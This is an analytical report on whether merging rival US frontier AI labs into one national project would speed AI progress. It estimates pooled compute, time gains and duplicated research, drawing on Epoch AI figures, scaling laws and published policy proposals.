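# Would merging rival frontier AI labs speed up AI progress? Pooled compute, talent and data

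## What would a merged AI project combine?

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each has its own computing power (compute), researchers and data, and keeps many of its methods secret from the others. In recent years politicians, researchers and a few executives have discussed replacing some of this rivalry with a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In the most far-reaching version, called a merged project here, one organisation would take over the compute, staff and data of several labs.

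The argument that a merged project would be faster rests on pooling resources and avoiding duplicated work. With every leading lab's chips, it could attempt a training run larger than any one lab could manage, or run many more experiments at once. Its researchers could read each other's results the day they came in, and its data would include whatever each lab had gathered from its own users and contractors. If five labs now clean the same web text, fix the same training faults and rediscover the same trick, one team could do that work while the other four took on something new. The argument assumes only that the labs' rivalry wastes a good deal of effort, not that governments are good at research.

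### Who has proposed one

While chairing the Senate intelligence committee, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wondered aloud at an AI conference in Washington whether national security would call for merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps Amazon. He noted that the country did not have "three Manhattan Projects, we had one". According to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), the bill he announced in July 2026 would instead require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment. His office's announcement, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), lists promoting competition among his priorities.

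The closest thing to an official proposal for a merged project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It recommended two specific measures, neither of which would merge companies. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest federal priority for industrial supplies, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that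 the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The following year, the Commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, as the Indian newspaper The Tribune reported in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer to describing an actual merger. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that most AI runs on). He calls his main claim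 descriptive, meaning that he expects this to happen whether or not anyone likes it. The project might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or it might be a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government.

Speed is only part of Aschenbrenner's case, and not the largest part. He also thinks that private companies cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command something so powerful. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might be set up, also starts from the labs' vulnerability to espionage and sabotage. Someone who accepts these arguments might want a merged project even if it were slower.

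Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sounded sympathetic to public control without proposing a merger. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in early 2026, Futurism quoted him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. His remark leaves open whether one team or several would build it.

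Unlike the earlier proposals, the newest one would end duplication in order to spend less. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn them into public agencies. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, and public utilities would run the data centres. Cooperation would replace "dueling training runs", and the public would limit the resources that go into training according to cost and benefit. The plan is not designed for maximum speed, since it would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave.

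In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that pooling all Western compute would, by itself, speed up AGI development. But they think a central project could also lose speed through bureaucracy, less innovation from having fewer projects, and Chinese attempts to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. China might also centralise in response, in which case the US would speed up without gaining a larger lead. They do not find the overall effect obvious, and they do not quantify any of these factors. Their tentative verdict that centralisation is "probably net bad" rests on the danger of concentrated power, not on a finding that a merged project would be slow.

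Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets are a process of discovery, in which firms try different ideas and competition sorts them. Under nationalisation, he says, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. He is objecting to government control, but part of his argument applies equally to a private merger, since combining labs into one company with one research plan also removes rivals who might have tried something else. The other part, about political decision-making, would apply to state-owned labs even if they stayed separate.

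By the end of September 2026 the US government had announced no plan to merge the labs, but it had claimed a say over releases. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of its GPT-5.6 model, and officials approved early customers one at a time, as Shakeel Hashim recounts in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. An August statement from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), describes the formal framework, Executive Order 14409, as a voluntary review before release.

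Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on their own initiative to create a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Anthropic had suggested a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the three did not need one. Shared standards of this kind would not combine the companies' compute, talent or data.

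### How labs make a frontier model

What a merger could speed up depends on how labs develop models today. Researchers begin by training many small models, changing one thing at a time (the mix of data, the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it) and checking whether the result improves. Most ideas fail, and researchers repeat the promising changes at larger sizes because an improvement that works in a small model can vanish in a big one. Experiment compute is the compute used for these tests, for synthetic data and for models that are never released to the public.

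Pre-training comes next, and it usually makes up the bulk of what people picture as "training a model". The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It receives a passage of text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly towards the right answer. This happens trillions of times. A common rule of thumb gives the cost:

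C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters used for each token, and D the number of tokens. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100e would finish the training run in about 35 days.

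Pre-training produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions poorly. To turn it into a usable product, the lab then post-trains it on examples of good answers and on human-feedback data, which consists of people's ratings, corrections and comparisons of its outputs. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task or mathematics problem many times and a checker scores the attempts. Training then strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A released model's final training run includes both its pre-training and its post-training.

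Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Much of it serves customers, but the lab's own research uses inference too. Reinforcement learning requires the model to make many attempts, and researchers use existing models to write code and produce training data for the next one.

Pooling would affect these stages unevenly. Four times as many chips could in principle cut the 35-day run to nine days, or allow a run four times as large in the same 35 days. They could also run four times as many experiments in parallel, but they would do much less to speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. A merged project that inherited every lab's users would also inherit their demand for inference, so it could move the chips that serve customers to research only by turning customers away.

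### Leases, consortia and mergers

Labs can pool resources in several ways, of which a full merger is the most complete. A lease provides only compute. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google, a direct competitor, without handing over its research programme. In a research consortium, separate companies pay for joint work on problems they share, while each keeps its products and, usually, its best secrets. American chip makers did this through SEMATECH from the late 1980s, with government money as well as their own.

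Hadshar and Davidson describe another possibility, in which a central project would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to the state of the art with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The companies would still compete in everything after pre-training.

| Form | Compute | Researchers | Data | Who picks the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
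| Lease | One lab pays to use another firm's chips | Stay in their own labs | Stays in each lab | Each lab |
| Research consortium | A joint facility beside the members' own | Some work on the joint programme | Whatever members agree to share | Members together, for the joint programme only |
| Central pre-training | One pool for pre-training | One central team, rival teams afterwards | Joint for pre-training, separate afterwards | The centre for pre-training, companies for the rest |
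| Full merger | One pool | One staff | One collection | One management |

Some large AI collaborations involve little pooling between rival labs. In Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank presented at the White House, suppliers, investors and partners are building new capacity, largely for one lab. Microsoft, Nvidia, Arm and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX are also participants, but Google and Anthropic are not, and no two leading labs are combining their research. Even so, a Yale expert holds that the venture breaks American antitrust law, Fortune reported in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025). The objection suggests that a real merger of rivals would meet considerable legal resistance without an act of Congress.

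### Public money and state ownership

Most of the proposals combine pooling with two other changes, which makes the effect of pooling look bigger than it is. One of these changes is more government support. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the Commission asked for funding and priority supplies. Either would increase the supply of compute even if the labs remained rivals. Suppose a merger gives the project three times the compute of today's largest lab, and new public money then doubles the total. The project has six times as much compute as that lab, but the merger only tripled it, and the government could have spent the same money on separate labs. An estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much compute a national project could command also depends heavily on government spending.

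State ownership, the other addition, does not by itself pool compute, talent or data. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls. His examples include the US government's stake in the chip maker Intel and reported talks about a 5 percent public stake in OpenAI. Thierer cites a larger demand, Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the big AI companies. Even if a government owned half of each of the five labs, they could still repeat each other's experiments. Private owners could also merge their labs without any state ownership, if competition law allowed it.

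### Faster than the leading lab, or than all of them?

A merged project might be much faster than the leading lab alone but no faster than all the labs together. If four labs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute, their merger has 100. That is 2.5 times the leading lab's compute, but the total across the labs is unchanged because merging creates no new chips.

The leading-lab baseline suits the question of when the first system of a given ability will appear, and is the natural choice for people worried about a race with China. But it makes the merger look better than it is, because it counts the other labs' chips as a pure gain. Those labs were already using the chips to train other models and test other ideas, some of which the leader would eventually have picked up.

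Compared with all the labs together, a merged project has the same resources, so it can speed up progress only by using them better. It could do bigger training runs where size matters, repeat less work and share results faster. But bureaucracy and the loss of variety can easily outweigh these gains. Much of the disagreement over merging arises because supporters compare the merged project with a single lab, while critics compare it with all the labs together.

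### A single jump or a lasting rise

The other distinction concerns time. Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. (Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability.) Suppose the leading lab's effective compute grows fourfold every year, and a merger multiplies it once by 2.5. The merged project moves ahead on the same curve by

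ln 2.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.66 years,

or about eight months. If growth then continues at the old pace, the project stays eight months ahead of where the leader would have been. Ten years later it is still eight months.

Unlike a one-time jump, a lasting change in the rate of progress has an effect that grows over time. If the merger made progress 25 percent faster permanently, work that would have taken five years would take four. If the project instead got its eight-month jump but committees and departures slowed its later progress by a fifth, it would lose the advantage in a little over three years.

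It is tempting to suppose that more experiment compute must raise the rate permanently, since more experiments mean more discoveries. A standard model from the economics of growth suggests caution. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the research input, which includes both people and experiment compute:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra input helps, and it is below one if additional researchers and experiments partly repeat each other. The exponent β is positive if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and k is the overall productivity of the research. When a merger multiplies R by some factor m, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of m^λ. A then climbs faster, which increases the denominator and brings the growth rate back towards its old value. In the end, A is higher than it would have been by a factor of m^(λ/β), but it grows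 no faster than before. The research gain is therefore also a jump, spread over a longer period. That period could last years, so a temporary rise may be nearly as important as a lasting one when forecasting the next three or four years.

The result changes if AI systems take over enough of the research. R then grows along with A, because better models are better researchers, and an early jump in compute can speed up all later progress. If this feedback is strong enough, an eight-month gain at the right moment could grow into a much larger one. Hadshar and Davidson take seriously the possibility that a leading project could pull decisively ahead in this way once it has automated AI research, though they think outside oversight and compulsory sharing of models could prevent it.

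## How much faster would pooled computing power make it?

Compute is the easiest of the pooled resources to measure, because outsiders can estimate roughly how much each lab has. The best public figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American labs in December 2025. It lists Google and Meta by their AI divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, and xAI as SpaceXAI, the name it took after SpaceX bought it.

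| Lab | Median estimate, H100e | 90 percent interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures include all the chips a lab uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns them. Google hardware that Anthropic rents therefore counts once, for Anthropic. Epoch AI (2026) converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. At that precision an H100 performs nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twice the 16-bit speed used in the earlier training example. The choice of precision hardly affects comparisons between labs.

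Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same answer. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, which is not a neutral source, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as selecting ads.

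The medians add up to 6.13 million H100e, about 3.5 times what OpenAI had. Epoch did not calculate this sum or the conversions into months below. Moving one lab at a time to an end of its interval gives multiples from 2.8 to 3.9. The multiple is lowest if DeepMind had far more compute than its median estimate, making it the largest lab, and highest if Meta had far more than its median.

A government could also seize the chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes. Epoch estimates that Google operates 3.4 million H100e in total and Meta 1.7 million. Including all of these chips would bring the pool to almost five times OpenAI's compute, or somewhat less after subtracting the Google chips that Anthropic already rents. But this would mean taking over much of the cloud and advertising business as well as merging the labs.

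### Would the multiple shrink?

Pooling would multiply the largest lab's compute by one divided by its share of the total. OpenAI had 28 percent of the five-lab total, so pooling would give it 3.5 times as much compute. A lab that already had half the total would only double its compute.

The ratio of the labs' combined compute to the largest lab's did not shrink in 2025. Epoch's medians for December 2024 add up to about 1.47 million H100e, again 3.5 times the largest lab's compute (DeepMind's at the time, though its estimate has a very wide interval). But the trend since then favours OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that both will roughly quadruple their compute in 2026, while the world's total triples. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, about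 three times the 2025 figure.

If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year and the other three labs triple theirs, the multiple falls to about 3.1 at the end of 2026 and 2.7 a year later. If Anthropic instead catches up with OpenAI, as some of the third-party forecasts that Epoch cites imply, the multiple stays at about 3.4 at the end of 2026. It cannot fall below two while the top two labs have equal compute, so the gain from merging shrinks quickly only if a single lab pulls away from the rest. OpenAI expected to do that, according to a memo described by Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's plans at seven to eight gigawatts by the end of 2027 and called its own expansion "materially ahead and widening".

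### From a multiple to months

The conversion of a one-time jump into time, used earlier for a hypothetical merger, works for any multiple m and any yearly growth factor g:

months gained = 12 × ln m / ln g

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. With m = 3.5 and g = 4, the merger would put OpenAI's compute about 11 months ahead of its trend. If it stayed on that trend without merging, OpenAI would reach the pool's end-2025 compute in late 2026.

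That is the gain in hardware, and it overstates the gain in capability because algorithmic efficiency improves too. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Their uncertainty was large, and sixfold is a reasonable upper value to try. Multiplying these gains by fourfold hardware growth gives a 12- to 24-fold rise in effective compute each year. At that rate, the leading lab makes the same 3.5-fold gain on its own in five to six months, so the merger saves only that much time.

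| Pool compared with the largest lab | Physical compute growing 4× a year | Effective compute growing 12× a year | Effective compute growing 24× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 3.5 times | 11 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 2.7 times | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The effective-compute columns are the better guide to when a given capability will arrive. Their figures could still be too low, because they leave out any effect the merger would have on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and the merged project could run many more of them.

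We can roughly estimate this effect with the growth model introduced earlier, assuming that research input is the geometric mean of people and experiment compute and that the exponent λ is one half. With 3.5 times the experiment compute and the same people, algorithmic progress at first speeds up by a factor of 3.5^(1/4), or about 1.37. Methods that would have become three times as efficient in a year become about 4.5 times as efficient, which is worth roughly two more months by the end of that year. Both assumptions are guesses. Someone who thinks labs have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them would choose a higher exponent for compute and get a larger gain.

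Compute would also matter more if AI systems did most of the research. In *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025 to accompany the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 35 percent of its compute for research experiments and another 5 to 10 percent to run the AI systems that designed them. That split assumes the scenario's very fast progress. If progress were that fast, pooling compute through a merger would speed up research more than the table shows.

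### Diminishing returns

A merger with 3.5 times the compute would not produce a model 3.5 times as good. The best-known formula for the relationship dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

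L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. For a fixed budget, Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing N and D in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Until then, labs had built larger models and trained them on too little text.

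Take the earlier example of a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.801. With 3.5 times the compute, the lab can increase both N and D by a factor of √3.5, or 1.87, and the loss falls to 1.782. Another 3.5-fold increase, which now costs 3.5 times as much as the last one, brings it to 1.767. So the first step reduces the loss by 0.019 and the second by 0.016. Even the first removes only about 17 percent of the loss that training could still remove. (Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that the published constants were badly fitted. Their corrected constants make it about 20 percent.)

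A one percent fall in loss can accompany a noticeable improvement in what a model can do, but the formula does not give the size of that improvement. It also covers only pre-training, while labs now put substantial compute into reinforcement learning. Many labs train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because such models are cheaper to run. Despite these limits, each further gain still requires multiplying compute, as the formula implies. At fourfold annual growth, the leading lab gets a 3.5-fold increase in compute every 11 months anyway, so a merger would give it one of those increases early.

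### Epoch's estimate for a national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch, July 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify a national project. Berg and Ho imagined a US government project that would consolidate private AI compute and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support so that they could focus on physical limits. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

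They estimated the available compute in two ways. First, they assumed that the project would spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo program at its peak, 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion a year today. It would spend this for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, while chips gave 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Running all the hardware at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days would yield a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Second, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave 27 million H100 equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their main estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, lies between the two. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model known at the time, and they put it about two years ahead of the existing trend.

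They thought electricity was a manageable problem. They calculated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and noted that developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project first in the queue, or requisition power from plants near large sites such as the one in Abilene, Texas.

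This estimate now looks optimistic. At the end of 2025 OpenAI needed 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e, and at that ratio 27 million would need nearly 30 gigawatts. Newer chips would reduce that considerably, but probably not to 7.4 gigawatts. Berg and Ho also multiplied their power requirement by the 40 percent utilisation rate, but a chip doing useful arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak can draw well over 40 percent of its full power.

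Berg and Ho separately estimate that consolidation alone would "likely move scaling about a year" forward. They explain in a note that it would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five, even if the project devoted no larger a share of its chips to its biggest run than labs do now. If compute grows fourfold a year, that equals 12 to 14 months of growth. Epoch's later lab-by-lab figures point to a slightly smaller multiple of 3.5, or about 11 months. The two estimates are close, although Berg and Ho do not show how they obtained theirs.

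Public money explains less of the rest of the two-year gain than the comparison with Apollo suggests. Berg and Ho found that an Apollo-sized budget would buy roughly what American companies were going to buy anyway. Their project gets so far ahead by using almost all of the country's AI hardware for a single 100-day training run, which would leave none of those chips free for serving customers or testing other ideas. One lab could do something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI's December 2025 fleet, running at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak for 100 days, could in principle have completed a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 30 times the largest that Berg and Ho knew of. No lab does this, because labs have other uses for their chips, including the experiments that precede a final training run.

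They themselves list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Buying on this scale could raise chip prices, an effect they left out. Some steps also take time however many chips are available, such as trial runs at intermediate sizes to reduce the risk of a failed large run. They note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and demanded much more human effort than expected.

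Private spending has since overtaken the budget in the study. Epoch expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling, the company alone will have about 28 million H100e at the end of 2027, slightly more than Berg and Ho allotted to the whole national project, though OpenAI's internal forecasts suggest somewhat slower growth. Their argument about consolidation still holds, since a pool of several labs would always be larger than any one of them, but a run of the size they described now looks possible for a private company.

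### Chips that already serve customers

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran its products for around a billion users, leaving some 900,000 H100e for research and training. If all the labs divide their compute in roughly the same way and keep doing so after a merger, the multiple for research is still 3.5. Comparing the whole pool of 6.13 million H100e with OpenAI's 900,000 gives a multiple of almost seven, but this exaggerates the gain because it assumes that the merged project stops serving every customer while OpenAI alone would keep serving its own.

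A merged project could also switch its inference chips to research. If half the pool had been serving customers, this would double the research compute, equivalent to another six months of hardware growth. But this gain doesn't require a merger. OpenAI could double its own research compute by shutting down ChatGPT, though it has good reasons not to.

Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much revenue a lab could lose by diverting chips from customers to research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. By the outlet's estimate, no more than 27 percent of that went on serving paying customers, down from as much as 44 percent a year earlier. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. The $2.4 billion spent on serving customers supported $16.3 billion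 of revenue, so diverting those chips would cost Anthropic almost seven dollars of sales for every dollar of compute it gained for research, leaving it less to spend on the next generation of chips.

A government could replace the lost revenue with public money, but it would still have to tell hospitals, banks, software firms and its own agencies that the models they rely on were going offline. The labs also have little spare compute. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026) reports that both companies were seeking sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while their gigawatt projects lagged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.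 A merged project that kept its customers would face constant pressure to move chips from research to inference.

### Rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 48 percent of the five-lab pool, but they rent nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Merging the two labs would therefore combine their rental contracts but not change who owns the data centres.

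Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By November its total commitments had reached about $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports. Many of these contracts are hard to leave. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 whether or not it uses the chips, and it can end the agreement only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Its agreement with Amazon, worth at least $110 billion, has similar terms.

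A merged project would take over these bills along with the chips, including bills for capacity that a single organisation might have planned differently. It would not control all the compute that runs the labs' models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using hardware that Epoch thinks may reach a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI probably cannot reassign that hardware to research. The labs' chips also come from several makers, which makes it harder to use them all in one training run.

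### Giving more compute to one lab

A government that wanted a leading lab to have more compute would not need to merge it with the others. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the five labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Compute outside the five labs served smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image and video generators, biology, robotics and much else.

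Raising OpenAI from 1.74 million H100e to the size of the whole pool would have taken 4.4 million more, or about 44 percent of the operating chips that none of the five labs was using. Those chips had users too, many of them outside the United States, so this would have caused some disruption. But the government could have spread the purchase over a year or two by giving one lab priority for new chips, much as the DX rating gives priority to defence suppliers. OpenAI's rivals would have kept their existing compute and could have continued their independent research. The same measure could also favour two or three labs.

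This alternative gets harder if the leaders dominate the market. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. Few chips would then be left outside the labs to redirect, and the labs' growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make more. In 2025, Dean forecast that concentration would rise, with the largest two or three companies each holding 15 to 20 percent of world compute by the end of 2027.

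### Anthropic's lease from a rival

Labs also rent compute from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built before SpaceX bought the company. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using five months earlier. The agreement also covered part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Epoch suspected the price included a large premium.

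In February Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". The two companies still enlarged their deal several times, and by November it was capped at $120.5 billion and expected to cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month.

SpaceX continued its own research while renting out capacity. In its listing prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to others. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without requiring it to share methods or staff, and left SpaceXAI free to pursue different ideas. It also suggests that rivalry does not leave many chips idle for long, because a lab with spare capacity can sell it to one that needs more.

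Leasing has limits as a substitute for pooling. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in early 2027, which is a short time for a lab that plans its training runs around the capacity. A rival close to the lead would also hesitate to rent out chips it needed for its own next model, even at a good price. But a later merger could not add compute that a leading lab was already renting from its rivals.

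## How much of the labs' work is duplicated?

Supporters of a merged project also expect it to stop the labs from spending their chips on the same work. The most visible duplication is in final training runs, since every lab trains its own flagship model on much the same public text to do much the same things. Eliminating all but one of these runs would not save much compute, because they take up a small share of what the labs use for research.

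### What research compute goes on

The best evidence comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Denain and Wu calculated the cost of a final training run from the number of operations it needed. They divided that number by the speed a chip achieves in practice, usually 15 to 35 percent of its peak, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Because a lab pays for a model's development months before releasing it, they matched each year's spending to the models released in the year starting one quarter later.

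| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went on experiment compute, including basic research.

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2 percent, which is probably too low because the experiments behind Hailuo remain in the total. Z.ai's spending figure covers only rented compute, so its true share may be a little lower than the table suggests. The OpenAI estimate is for 2024, before reinforcement learning took up much of the labs' training compute.

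The shares also measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle between experiments and jobs fail and need debugging. If OpenAI's experiments used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18 percent of the operations, which is still a minority.

### What pooling would free

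A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, gives the possible saving. Suppose there are N equal labs, and each spends a share d of its research compute on work that all the others also do. A merged project does that work once, which frees this share of the total:

d × (N − 1) / N

If five equally sized labs each used 10 percent of their research compute on interchangeable final training runs, doing just one of those runs would free 8 percent of their combined research compute. A merged project would probably use the freed compute immediately for a bigger run, since bigger runs are one of the main reasons to merge. To save much more, a merger would have to eliminate repeated experiments.

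| Share of each lab's research that all the others repeat (d) | Freed by merging two labs | Freed by merging five labs | Increase in distinct work, five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 1.09 times |
| 30% | 15% | 24% | 1.32 times |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 1.67 times |

The last column compares the merged project with the five labs combined, assuming the project puts all the freed compute into work nobody was doing before.

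The saving is smaller for real labs because they have unequal amounts of compute. Suppose the common work takes the same amount of compute in every lab and uses half of the smallest lab's. By the estimates for December 2025, in which SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute, merging the five would free about 20 percent of the total instead of 40. But the formula ignores work that only some labs repeat. If each lab devotes 30 percent of its research to work that exactly one other lab also does, merging them all frees another 15 percent.

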